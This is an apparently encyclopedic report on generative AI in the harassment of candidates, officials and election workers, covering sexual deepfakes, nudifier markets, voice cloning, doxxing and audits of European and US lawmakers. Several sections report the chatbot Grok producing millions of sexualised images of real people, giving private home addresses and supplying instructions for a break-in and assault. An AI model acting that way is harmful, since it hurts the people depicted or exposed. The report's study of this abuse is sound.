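# Generative AI and the harassment of candidates, officials and election workers

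## The people targeted and the forms the harassment takes

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt or a sample. Since simple image generators reached the public in 2022, people have used generative AI to harass candidates, officeholders and election workers. They make fake sexual pictures of politicians, fake videos of councillors talking nonsense, and recordings that imitate someone's voice. Women are the targets in most known cases of sexual fakes. The harassment matters for democracy as well as for policing, because someone who expects it may decide not to stand for election or re-election.

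### Candidates, office-holders and election staff

Candidates need strangers to learn their names and faces, so the usual advice on avoiding abuse suits them poorly. Before the 2024 election, CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised election officials to make their personal social media accounts private so that harassers would have less access to their image and voice, but a candidate who did the same would be campaigning less. Harassers can also use old material. Stephan (2025), in *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, describes a Florida city commissioner whose harassers used photographs from her personal Instagram account dating from three years before she took office.

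Office-holders (ministers, members of parliament, mayors, councillors) have less choice about exposure, because their institutions publish their portraits. One official portrait is enough to make a sexual fake, according to *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026), an audit of European parliamentarians. National figures usually have staff and access to lawyers, but Stephan points out that local politicians often have small budgets and few people to deal with an attack.

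Harassment also targets the people who run elections. An election official is the person responsible for elections in a jurisdiction, and election workers are the permanent or temporary staff who carry them out. Poll workers, who may serve for only a day or two, are private citizens who have no press office and did not seek public attention. Obscurity used to offer some protection, since only people with a huge online presence had enough pictures online for AI to copy them. Now a single profile photograph is enough, as the computer scientist Hany Farid explains in The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report.

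### Threat, harassment and abuse

Everyday speech runs these three words together. The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026), by a US law and policy institute, separates them, with definitions in pop-up messages for the officials who took part:

- A threat is an explicit or implicit expression of an intention to harm someone, or people associated with them, that implies imminent risk.
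- Harassment is persistent, uninvited behaviour that causes distress, fear or discomfort, such as stalking.
- Abuse is a demeaning or offensive remark, gesture or action that upsets, belittles or humiliates.

A sexual fake posted once is abuse, and thirty of them posted during a campaign are also harassment. A fake video of the target being shot is arguably a threat even without words, since the definition includes implicit threats. The Brennan Center's headline figure combines abuse, harassment and threats, so on its own it cannot show how many officials feared for their safety. This report also uses "harassment" as a general term for all three where the distinction doesn't matter.

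### What people do with the tools

A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. It is one kind of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which also includes real photographs made or shared without permission. Stephan lists three ways to produce a fake: put the target's face on an existing pornographic video, alter a clothed photograph so that the person appears undressed, or generate a new picture from scratch. An app, site or model that makes clothed people appear undressed is called a nudifier. Most nudifier apps rely on a model trained to predict how the person would look naked, and some use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the reach of the maker's controls. In Northern Ireland, a face-swapped pornographic video of Cara Hunter spread across WhatsApp weeks before the 2022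 legislative election.

Shultz found web pages that let visitors make a fake nude of a named politician in a few clicks. These pages, which the audit calls gateways, put the politician's biography and ordinary photographs beside a link to a nudifier. The usual remedy is a takedown, in which a platform or host removes content after a report or an order, but other people can't report an image that stays on its maker's computer.

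Other fakes show the target being hurt. The Nerve reports that someone made an AI video showing Jess Asato, a British MP who campaigns for tougher laws on such material, being chloroformed in preparation for rape. Small true details make such fakes worse. Caitlin Roper, an Australian activist, told the New York Times that some of the videos of her showed her in a blue floral dress she owns. She had worn it in a newspaper photograph some years earlier.

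A cloned voice is synthetic speech modelled on recordings of a real person. Cloning once required hours of recordings but now requires less than a minute of audio, according to The Star. A harasser can clone the target's own voice, for instance to make an election official appear to say something false about the vote count. Harassers can also clone other people's voices. CISA foresaw fake voter calls that would use AI-written scripts and cloned voices to overwhelm an election office's phone lines. The same tools help with swatting, which is making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home. One serial swatter played simulated gunfire to suggest that a shooter was outside a high school in Washington state. Swatters have targeted the homes of chief election officials in the United States, a CISA representative told Lawfare, but that account does not link the calls to AI.

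Personalised abusive text is the least visible form. Language models, the AI behind chatbots, can write large numbers of insults and threats, each worded differently. *PersonaHate* (2026) had eight models write hate speech against 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 personas, to create training material for hate-speech detectors. The study is good evidence that models can do this, but it doesn't show that anyone has flooded an election office this way. Outside the laboratory, a chatbot has tailored text to a single person. The Star reports that a lawyer in Minneapolis said Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had given an anonymous user detailed instructions for breaking into the lawyer's house and sexually assaulting him.

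Harassment can also take the form of a mocking serial, a run of AI clips that repeatedly ridicule the same person. Hall, in *Oldham council leader condemns ‘racist and malicious’ deepfake videos shared online*, reports on one from the north of England, in which clips in a local Facebook group had the council leader, Arooj Shah, make false claims about council finances in an exaggerated South Asian accent. Such a series falls under the Brennan Center's definition of harassment because it is persistent, even if no single clip contains a threat.

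Doxxing means publishing someone's home address or other private details so that others can reach them. CISA warned in 2024 that AI could make it easier by pulling together scattered public information. For *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré asked the free web version of Grok for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures, using prompts as short as a name and the word "address". According to Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, the chatbot gave correct current home addresses for at least ten of them. Poll workers, who are generally not public figures either, are similarly exposed.

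### Harassment and deception

Fakes can harass the person they depict, by frightening, shaming or wearing them down, and they can also deceive voters. Most early debate about deepfakes dealt with deception, and many fakes only deceive. Hall mentions a video that falsely appeared to show the MP George Freeman leaving the Conservatives for another party. It contained nothing sexual or violent, and its obvious use was to mislead people about his allegiance. The Oldham clips combined harassment and deception, with a racist caricature aimed at Shah and false statements about public money aimed at voters.

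A deepfake can be used to harass someone even when everyone knows it is fake. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, argues that the main victim of a sexual deepfake is the person in it, whereas the main victim of an ordinary deception is the fooled viewer. The maker takes control of how the target appears in public, whether or not anyone believes the fake. Mahr gives the example of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who faced a wave of sexual abuse and rape threats after a fabricated pornographic video of her circulated in 2018, although few people believed it was real. In Stephan's collection of 100 cases against public officials, several of the images were crude and easy to recognise as fakes but still humiliated their targets.

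Crude fakes can also deceive people. Stephan also recounts how a journalist asked the Ukrainian parliamentarian Svitlana Zalishchuk whether she had really run naked through the streets of Kyiv, months after manipulated nude images of her circulated on Twitter.

An "AI-generated" label may correct a voter's false belief, but it does very little for a woman whose colleagues have all seen a fake picture of her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, makes the point more generally: some synthetic content does harm even when everyone can identify it as synthetic, so detection alone cannot deal with it. The term "disinformation" can mislead here because it normally means falsehoods spread for profit or to deceive the public, which leaves out fakes that nobody believes. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) avoids this problem by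 treating gendered disinformation as both a strategy for silencing women and gender-diverse people and a form of violence against them.

### Older than AI

This kind of harassment predates image generators. The images of Zalishchuk date from 2014. In a 2016 survey of 55 women parliamentarians from 39 countries, which Stephan cites, 42 percent had seen extremely humiliating or sexually charged images of themselves on social media, some of them doctored nudes. Harassment also takes the form of written abuse. *Gendered disinformation as violence* (2025) includes a count from Brazil's 2024 city elections in which a third of 4,700 YouTube comments attacked women politicians personally. The attacks were misogynistic throughout, and some women were also attacked for being transgender or for their age. Human Rights Watch's *Alarming Attacks on Women Politicians* (2026) places technology-facilitated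 sexual violence within a worldwide pattern of political violence against women in public life.

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of an anonymous Reddit user, "deepfakes", who began posting fabricated pornographic videos of celebrities in 2017, according to The Decoder. People later came to associate the word with worries about forged speeches by presidents.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

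Writing on this subject often runs three claims together:

1. The abuse exists.
2. AI has increased it.
3. It keeps people out of public life.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a form of abuse exists, but measuring how common it is requires a defined group of people and the same search for every one of them. Stephan gathered cases from English-language news, incident databases and research papers, and warns that they cannot show prevalence anywhere, partly because many victims never report the abuse. Shultz searched known deepfake sites for the names of nearly all sitting members of the lower or single chambers of the EU's national parliaments. This kind of search yields a rate and allows comparisons between groups, though it misses whatever circulates in private chats. The comparisons are often given as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by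 the odds in another, where 1 means no difference.

Showing that AI has increased the abuse requires measuring it the same way before and after the tools spread. A rising count of cases is weak evidence. Of Stephan's 100 cases, 92 date from 2022 or later, but Stephan allows that growing media attention may account for some of that, alongside better tools. At least 21 of the 100 involved older editing methods such as Photoshop. Some of today's nudifier users might also have sent a doctored photograph or an obscene letter twenty years ago, and to that extent AI has changed the form of the abuse but not the amount. In the Brennan Center's survey, 63 percent of officials are concerned that AI will make their work harder or more dangerous, but their concern is little evidence of what has already happened to them. CISA expected in 2024 that generative AI would amplify existing risks to elections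 and probably add no new ones. Testing that expectation requires baseline data, which are scarce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the lack of systematic data makes it difficult to assess how much AI adds to the overall risk of such crimes.

The claim that abuse keeps people out of politics is the hardest to test, because the usual records leave out people who decided not to stand. Researchers study political ambition, meaning a person's stated or shown willingness to stand for office or stay in it, but a survey of sitting politicians reaches only those who had already accepted the risk, which creates a selection effect. Personal testimony helps, but it is mixed. Sabrina Javellana, the Florida commissioner, did not seek re-election after sexual fakes of her appeared, overwhelmed by the volume of material and the cost of lawyers. Shah said that the Oldham videos would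 not deter her. Better evidence would compare similar people who did and did not face the abuse, or follow who stands and who leaves over several elections, and it would have to include people who thought about standing and never did.

Even if research firmly established that abuse drives people out of public life, it would not show how much AI contributes. Several women left the British Parliament before the 2019 general election, and some said they were leaving because of abuse and intimidation. Easy-to-use image generators did not reach the public until three years later.

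## How generative AI lowers the cost of harassment

People who think AI increases harassment usually argue that if abuse takes less money, skill and time to produce, more people will produce it and existing harassers will produce more. But how much AI helps depends on the task. A harasser has to find out about the target, make the material, deliver it and avoid getting caught. AI has made the material much easier, faster and less expensive to make. It helps much less with delivery, and a harasser who uses a company's chatbot may even be easier to catch.

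### Where AI saves effort and where it doesn't

Finding information about a national politician was already easy, since so much of it is public. AI saves more work when the target is obscure, as with the home addresses that Grok gave Harrison Dupré. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts that the company banned, describes a few users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT for information about people in the United States, the locations of federal buildings and guidance on face-swapping software. They also had it draft emails to state-level officials and policy analysts. OpenAI thought the emails resembled social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. The aim may therefore have been spying, but a harasser would want much the same research.

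Generative AI saves harassers the most work in making the material. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that the face-swapping programs of the 2010s took a lot of technical expertise and gave uneven results. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the change to 2023, when general-purpose AI models removed the need for technical skill.

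That date may be a little late. An undressing app of the 2010s already had more than 95,000 active users. It didn't work on men, because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) count nearly 200 nudifying programs that rest on older open-source models and need no technical skill. Viewers can often tell that the results are fake. Newer models made the images more realistic, but someone who only wanted to humiliate a woman had easy-to-use tools before 2022.

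How hard it is to deliver the material depends on who is meant to see it. Reaching the target has never taken much effort, because politicians publish an email address and read replies to their posts. Reaching an audience is harder, since it takes accounts with followers, and platforms remove fake accounts. AI helps a bit with running the accounts, but a chatbot can't supply followers. Some of the users described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

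Once a fake is public, other people and machines may spread it for free. Shultz points out that they can copy, re-share and index an image faster than anyone can track it down. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, ran 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures, including elected officials, pairing each name with the word "deepfake". According to Ding and colleagues, 99.69 percent of the searches returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. But people who type that word are already looking for fakes, so the audit is weak evidence of what a voter sees when searching for a candidate's name alone.

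Generative AI helps harassers least with staying anonymous. Anyone who types a plan into ChatGPT leaves a record with OpenAI, which uses such records as the starting point for its threat reports. An open-weight model running on a home computer leaves no such record. Even then, the harasser has to send the message from some account, and people could already hide their identities with throwaway email addresses and anonymous forums long before chatbots.

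### A worked example

Suppose someone wants to send 1,000 different abusive messages to a mayor's office. The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from a real campaign.

Writing 1,000 messages by hand, at five minutes each, takes about 83 hours, or two full working weeks. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies usually charge by the token. If each message is 400 tokens long, 1,000 messages use 400,000 tokens. Generating them would cost $4 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, or 40 cents at $1 per million. If the harasser runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the only running cost is electricity.

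If staff need two minutes to read and assess each message, 1,000 messages take them about 33 hours. Writing those messages by hand takes the harasser two and a half hours for every hour the office loses. With a model, the harasser spends almost no time and the office still loses the same 33 hours. This reversal matters more than the exact price of tokens, since someone willing to pay 40 cents to harass a mayor is unlikely to be deterred by a price of four dollars.

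In some ways, however, this example overstates what AI adds. A harasser could always paste one insult into 1,000 emails without AI, but staff could delete them all after reading one. Models can give every message its own wording and make each seem to come from a different person, as *PersonaHate* showed, so someone has to check every message for a real threat.

The example also leaves out delivery. Staff can block 1,000 messages from a single address with one click, so the harasser needs many accounts, and creating those takes time or money. The office may have software that sorts incoming mail, which would reduce the 33 hours but might miss the one serious threat. A harasser could also use a model to produce a single email, with the target's home address and a realistic picture of the front door, that is more frightening than 1,000 messages.

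### The trade in sexual fakes

Much of the research on harassment tools concerns sexual fakes. Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies behind AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) into 11 categories. People use training data, models and apps to produce the images, and websites and social platforms to spread them. They find the tools through search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and hobbyist communities. Code repositories, hosting companies and payment processors provide the underlying services.

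Nudifiers are easy to use partly because much of their infrastructure belongs to ordinary companies. Journalists who audited 85 nudifier websites found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that visitors to 53 could sign in with a Google account. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported in 2026 that Google's app store carried 55 apps that could depict women undressed or in skimpy clothing, and Apple's carried 47. Ding and colleagues cite the group's figures of 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue for these apps. The download figure doesn't measure abuse, since people may install such an app for other reasons.

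The availability of nudifiers in app stores can change quickly. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, reports that searches in both app stores for terms that promoters of nudifiers commonly use still turned up nudifiers in March 2026 but no longer did by June. The websites have been more persistent. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, from Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, covers August 2025 to March 2026 and describes nudifier services as "tenacious and adaptive" in the face of regulation and moderation.

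People who want a fake also get help from other users. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image*, studied 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums and 282,154 comments from 4chan, an anonymous message board, all from June to November 2025. On Reddit they found promoters who steer curious users towards commercial nudifiers and earn a commission through referral links. Only 4.7 percent of the Reddit items (3,683) mentioned a commercial nudifier, but newcomers hardly have to search for one because promoters have a financial reason to find them.

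The 4chan users were more technical and tended to look down on paid apps. Experienced members taught beginners to run open-weight models on their own machines, and others made fakes on request. Many knew about recent laws against sexual deepfakes and weren't worried by them. Medeiros and colleagues used software to label most of the comments. It was fairly reliable at identifying a poster's role, such as teacher or requester, but less reliable at identifying what the poster was doing, so the findings about roles are better supported than any count of requests.

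Graphika's *Abusing Athletes* found the same arrangement during the 2026 Winter Olympics. 4chan users requested sexual fakes of figure skaters and skiers, and more skilled users made them. CyberScoop reports that Open Measures, another research firm, also tracked the posts. The person asking needs no skill and possibly no money, only a volunteer willing to make the fake. Volunteers seem keener when the target is in the news. These targets were athletes, but candidates are also in the news during campaigns.

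Technical users use adapters, small add-on files that teach a general image model to draw one particular person. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two repositories where people share AI models. On the larger one for images, they found 34,439 models tagged as imitating a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. They examined about 2,000 models of real people more closely and found that 96 percent imitated women. Some makers said they had needed only 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

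A separate count in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) gives a similar total. It covers more than 221,000 adapters from the same site, of which about 15 percent, or roughly 33,000, imitate real individuals. The paper also reports that the share of the site's images rated unsuitable for general audiences rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024.

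Neither study shows how many sexual deepfakes people made. Someone who downloads a model can make thousands of images with it or none, and the images stay on private computers. The model makers' intentions are also partly guesswork. The site banned sexual depictions of real people, so few model makers used a tag like "nude", though 14.5 percent of the celebrity models carried the tag "sexy".

Hawkins and colleagues found no politicians among the people depicted by the 100 most downloaded celebrity models. Two of the models depicted groups, and the rest depicted actresses, musicians, performers in adult films and internet personalities. This suggests that most demand for these files had little to do with politics. Politicians can still be targeted, because someone can train a model of them or use a nudifier that needs no special model.

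The site changed its rules in 2025 to ban models of real people. Ding and colleagues report that users then downloaded more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to another repository. Copying a file is free, so once someone has trained a model, others can get it at almost no cost, even if the original is removed.

### Grok in January 2026

In the winter of 2025–26, X (formerly Twitter) briefly offered much the same service to all its users. Grok has an account on the platform, and users can summon it by name in a public reply. In late December they began asking it in large numbers to edit photographs of women and children by removing their clothes, adding a bikini or changing the pose. Grok posted the results publicly. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) stresses that plain requests worked and no one had to trick Grok.

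Several groups tried to count the images. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) did so for the New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, produced the widely quoted figure of three million. Bouchaud (2026) took an early sample for AI Forensics, a European research organisation, in *Grok Unleashed*. Genevieve Oh measured a single day's output, which Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

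| Count | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of anyone, swimwear included | About 3 million of 4.6 million images |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 sampled images |
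| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

The results are reasonably consistent. The New York Times figure averages about 8,300 images an hour over its period, and CCDH's averages about 11,400 over its own, using a broader definition.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and CCDH scaled that share up to an estimated total of 3,002,712. Sampling error alone would change that total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise in relative terms because it rests on 101 images, which scale up to about 23,000, give or take some 4,500.

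These margins cover only sampling error. The bigger uncertainty is about what the three million images showed. The definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't examine the prompts. The total therefore mixes altered photographs of real women with pictures of people who don't exist, and presumably with some that users wanted of themselves. Three million is a decent estimate of the number of sexualised images, but not of sexual deepfakes. Nobody has published the share that showed a real person without consent in a form that would let us estimate the number of deepfakes from the total.

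Engadget reports that CCDH's sample included Kamala Harris, the former US vice president, and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, whom Grok had put in a bikini. Bouchaud found that 6 percent of the sampled images showed public figures. Of the more than 350 people identified, about a third were political figures, including Ursula von der Leyen, Keir Starmer, Anne Hidalgo and Manon Aubry. But that list covers every kind of image, and many may have been harmless jokes. Politicians' share of the public-figure images could also differ from a third, because a few people (Donald Trump, Elon Musk, some footballers) appeared far more often than others. The great majority of the sampled images seem to have shown ordinary users or minor influencers.

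Unlike nudifier websites, Grok made the image for harassers and posted it in one step. In Bouchaud's collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95 percent were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 asked for an image. A woman who had posted a photograph could find the altered version directly beneath it, where her own followers would see it. Harassers therefore needed no followers of their own, and if they targeted a politician with a large following, many people could see the image.

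About 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images in the sample, a little over two each. The true average may be higher because the sample was partial, but the pattern looks more like many people making a few images each than a few people making thousands.

### Politicians in company threat reports

AI companies can see what people type into their chatbots, and some publish reports of misuse. The clearest case involving a politician concerns Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. OpenAI reports that in mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. The plan included posting and amplifying hostile comments, accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings, and using fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints in the name of foreign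 residents.

At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators searched for the campaign's hashtags and found memes and videos on several platforms, apparently none of them made with OpenAI's models. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, most of the posts on X had no engagement, and the most popular meme on one art-sharing site had 108 views. The user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said the accusation had no basis, according to Savov, in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*.

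This was a smear campaign more than harassment in the strict sense, but it is informative about costs. The wider programme that the user described had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and its own locally run AI models. It evidently had the means to produce text and pictures, but it couldn't get people to look at them.

Another case in the same report comes close to a controlled comparison. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from one prompt, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. The most viewed post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. Because the posts came from the same prompt, OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six posts are very few, and their wording differed, but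 the gap in views is so wide that it's hard to think of a better explanation.

Threat reports are biased because they cover only users whom the company caught on its own products, and the company chooses which cases to publish. Investigators can look up how many people viewed a public post, but they also can't see into a politician's inbox. If the fake complaints to Japanese politicians went out, only the recipients would know how many arrived or how they felt about them.

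### Was cost holding people back?

Cheaper, easier tools increase harassment only if some people were already willing to harass but were put off by the effort or expense. People with no wish to humiliate a councillor won't start because it has become easy, and those who already send crude insults may just switch to pictures.

The Grok episode suggests that many such people exist. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after X began limiting image generation to paying subscribers on 8 January. Verified users had made only 22 percent of the images before the change, according to AI Forensics, and made virtually all of them afterwards. So most of the earlier images came from people who stopped or went elsewhere rather than pay a modest fee. By mid-January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had also dropped from about half to under 10 percent,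 although X seems to have added other safeguards by then.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to the price. A subscription ties the account to a payment card, and some users may have feared being identified more than they minded paying. Others may have moved to Grok's separate app and website, which still produced sexual images that nobody outside the company could count. The fee clearly reduced public harassment on X, but its effect on the total is unknown.

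Publicity and a sense of permission seem to have driven the surge in Grok images at least as much as low cost. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok made 4.4 million images of all kinds, against 311,762 in the nine days before, a fourteenfold rise. The bot had already been free for days, and people were already using it to undress women, without the same effect. On 31 December a very large number of users learned about it and saw the platform's owner treating it as fun. The image-editing feature was new, as SpaceDaily notes, so some growth would have come anyway.

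Money doesn't seem to drive the hobbyists either. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 celebrity models, which had earned their makers about $1,500 in tips altogether, or roughly four cents a model. One user had uploaded 975 of them. People who do that much work for so little money probably weren't waiting for costs to fall, though better software did let them produce more. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads jumped in August 2024, when a more capable open-weight image model came out.

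The best objection to the cost argument is that attention is scarce, and this seems right for campaigns that need an audience. A harasser who wants a whole town to see a fake of its mayor has the same problem as the operation against Takaichi. The objection also applies to much sexual abuse. ISD found that public humiliation was a common motive among people who requested gendered deepfakes, and that some posted the results publicly to do as much damage as possible. AI can make the image for them, but they still have to find an audience unless they can reach the target's own, as they could on X.

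A harasser who sends threats directly to the target doesn't need followers or luck with an algorithm, because a threat works if one person reads it. An election office can't ignore its inbox during an election, because voters send questions there too, and someone on a small staff has to open each message and decide whether to call the police. The effort of writing something new each time used to limit how much of the staff's time one harasser could take up, and AI has reduced that effort more than any other part of the work.

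## Counts of lawmakers on deepfake sites

Since 2024 a few researchers have tried to measure how common sexual deepfakes of politicians are by searching websites known to host such fakes for the name of every member of a parliament. These audits consistently show a very large gap between women and men. They are a much less clear measure of how many politicians have had a fake made of them, because the researchers found no live fake image for most of the European lawmakers they counted.

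### How an audit works

The researchers compile a list of websites and search them for each lawmaker's name using Google Custom Search, which returns results only from chosen sites. For the largest audit, in July 2026, Shultz divided 160 domains among eight of these custom search engines and searched for 5,872 members of parliament in five days. The list covered sites that host sexual deepfakes, "celebrity leaks" and candid photographs such as upskirting. Only 36 of the domains returned any hits.

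Shultz then coded each hit by what it led to. The most serious code was for sites actively hosting a sexual deepfake. Other codes covered gateway pages, requests for fakes of a named politician, dead search results, and results from sites the authorities had taken down. Shultz didn't download or store any of the sexual images, which was the decent choice but means that others have no saved copies to check the coding against.

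A name search misses fakes shared in private chats, posted without a name, or hosted on sites outside the list. It can also overcount, because politicians share names with other people. To test for this, Shultz searched for 100 names from a name generator. Seven matched real adult performers, and the other 93 returned nothing, so the sites don't seem to create a page for any name someone types in.

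However, seven in a hundred is about the same as the share of women MPs the audit found, so the result depends on spotting and excluding people who share an MP's name. That should be easy when the page shows the politician's portrait, but harder when the search result is a dead link.

Shultz also takes the test to confirm that the hits reflect "targeted rather than indiscriminate activity", which goes a bit too far. A site that automatically copied politicians' biographies from an online encyclopedia would produce the same result, because invented people have no biographies to copy. The better evidence for targeting is that the sites include few men, though a program could also have picked out the women.

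### The first count, in the US Congress

The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation and campaigns for laws against sexual deepfakes, published the first audit in December 2024. Its researchers searched 11 well-known deepfake sites for the full names, abbreviations and nicknames of members of Congress, according to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*. They found 26 members, 25 of them women.

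The American Sunlight Project's *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, a statement on the findings, reports 35,239 "mentions" of 26 members and also describes these mentions as pieces of deepfake abuse. The two are different, because the same video can appear on several sites and one page can repeat a name in its title, tags and comments. The total averages about 1,355 mentions per member, but the number of separate images can't be worked out from it.

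Nearly one in six women in Congress appeared on the sites, compared with one in 386 men. The group says that women were 70 times more likely to be depicted, which is close to the odds ratio of about 73 that these shares imply. But this figure is based on a single man and would have halved if the researchers had found a second. The counts show that women were far more exposed, but they are too small to establish the exact ratio.

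The count also depends on the date of the search. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, says the 26 members were "currently or previously" on the sites, so the count included some material that was already gone. After the researchers alerted the members' offices, most of the remaining imagery disappeared within 48 hours. The researchers couldn't explain why and said it might be a coincidence. A search a week later that counted only live images would have found far fewer members.

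### From eight democracies to the European Union

Benjamin Shultz, the American Sunlight Project's lead researcher, later applied the method to eight democracies. In a post for the European Digital Media Observatory, he describes searching two dozen deepfake sites for the names of about 2,200 legislators. Dozens of the names turned up, and gender was by far the strongest predictor of which legislators appeared. These results are preliminary, and Shultz plans to present the full study at the end of 2026.

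The July audit covered all 27 EU countries. Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank where Shultz is a data fellow, published it in September 2026. The 5,872 names were 94.4 percent of the roughly 6,218 members of lower or single chambers. Shultz left out vacant seats, as well as non-binary, independent and non-attached members, who were too few for statistical analysis. The audit found 138 women, from 22 countries, and nine men.

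Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, gives the shares as 7.3 percent of the women and 0.2 percent of the men. If 138 women are 7.3 percent, there were about 1,890 women in the audit and about 3,982 men, and the more exact share for men is 0.23 percent. The odds ratio then follows in three steps:

- The audit found 138 women and didn't find the other 1,752, so the odds for women are 138 ÷ 1,752, or 0.0788.
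- It found nine men and didn't find the other 3,973, so the odds for men are 9 ÷ 3,973, or 0.00227.
- Dividing 0.0788 by 0.00227 gives an odds ratio of about 35.

This crude ratio does not account for other differences between the women and the men. Women MPs might, for example, be younger on average, or more common in countries where these sites are popular. Shultz therefore used logistic regression to estimate the effect of gender while holding constant age, political orientation, prominence, perceived migration background and whether the country had a law specifically on deepfakes. Ordinary logistic regression tends to exaggerate effects when the outcome is this rare, so Shultz used a version that corrects for this. The adjusted odds ratio was 33, so the other characteristics explain very little of the gap.

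Shultz describes this odds ratio as women being "33x more likely" to appear. An odds ratio can differ greatly from a ratio of likelihoods when events are common, but the two are nearly equal when events are rare. Here, dividing the share of women who appear by the share of men who do gives 32.

The small number of men is a bigger source of uncertainty. The crude ratio would have been about 26 with 12 men instead of nine, and about 52 with six. Eight of the nine men appeared only in search results that no longer led to any content. If the audit had counted only material that people could still find, it would have included at most one man, and the gap would have been even wider.

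In the next audit, reported in *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 domains for all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in the last week of September. They found 50, of whom 46 were women. That is about one in six women MEPs, compared with one in 14 women in the national parliaments. This difference doesn't show that MEPs are at greater risk, because the MEP search covered 40 more domains. The crude odds ratio for women MEPs compared with men is roughly 22, again based on very few men.

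The audits all found that women are far more exposed than men, and the gap is too large for coding errors to explain. But the audits aren't independent, since they share a method and Shultz worked on at least three of them. They also cover only sitting legislators, and no one has run a comparable search for candidates, councillors or election officials.

### Prominence, age, party and background

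Among women in the national parliaments, current and former cabinet ministers and party leaders had a substantially higher predicted exposure than other MPs. Shultz concludes that success has a downside for women that it doesn't have for men. The claim about women is well supported, but the contrast with men is harder to show because hardly any pattern among nine men could be statistically reliable.

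Fame could raise exposure in several ways. A minister's name attracts more searches, which gives the owner of a nudifier or gateway site a commercial reason to use it. More photographs of ministers are available to work from, and old search records have more time to accumulate over a long career. Seniority predicted little in the eight-country study, perhaps because long service isn't the same as high office, or because that smaller study had too few hits to detect a difference.

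The evidence on age is weak. Younger members of Congress were slightly more likely to appear in the 2024 audit, but age predicted little in the eight-country study.

Party doesn't seem to matter much. The American Sunlight Project found no link with a member's party or state. In the European Parliament, Shultz and colleagues found affected members in groups from The Left to the far-right ESN, so the problem crosses party lines. Showing that the risk is equal would require rates for each group, because a group with many women will probably have at least one affected member by chance.

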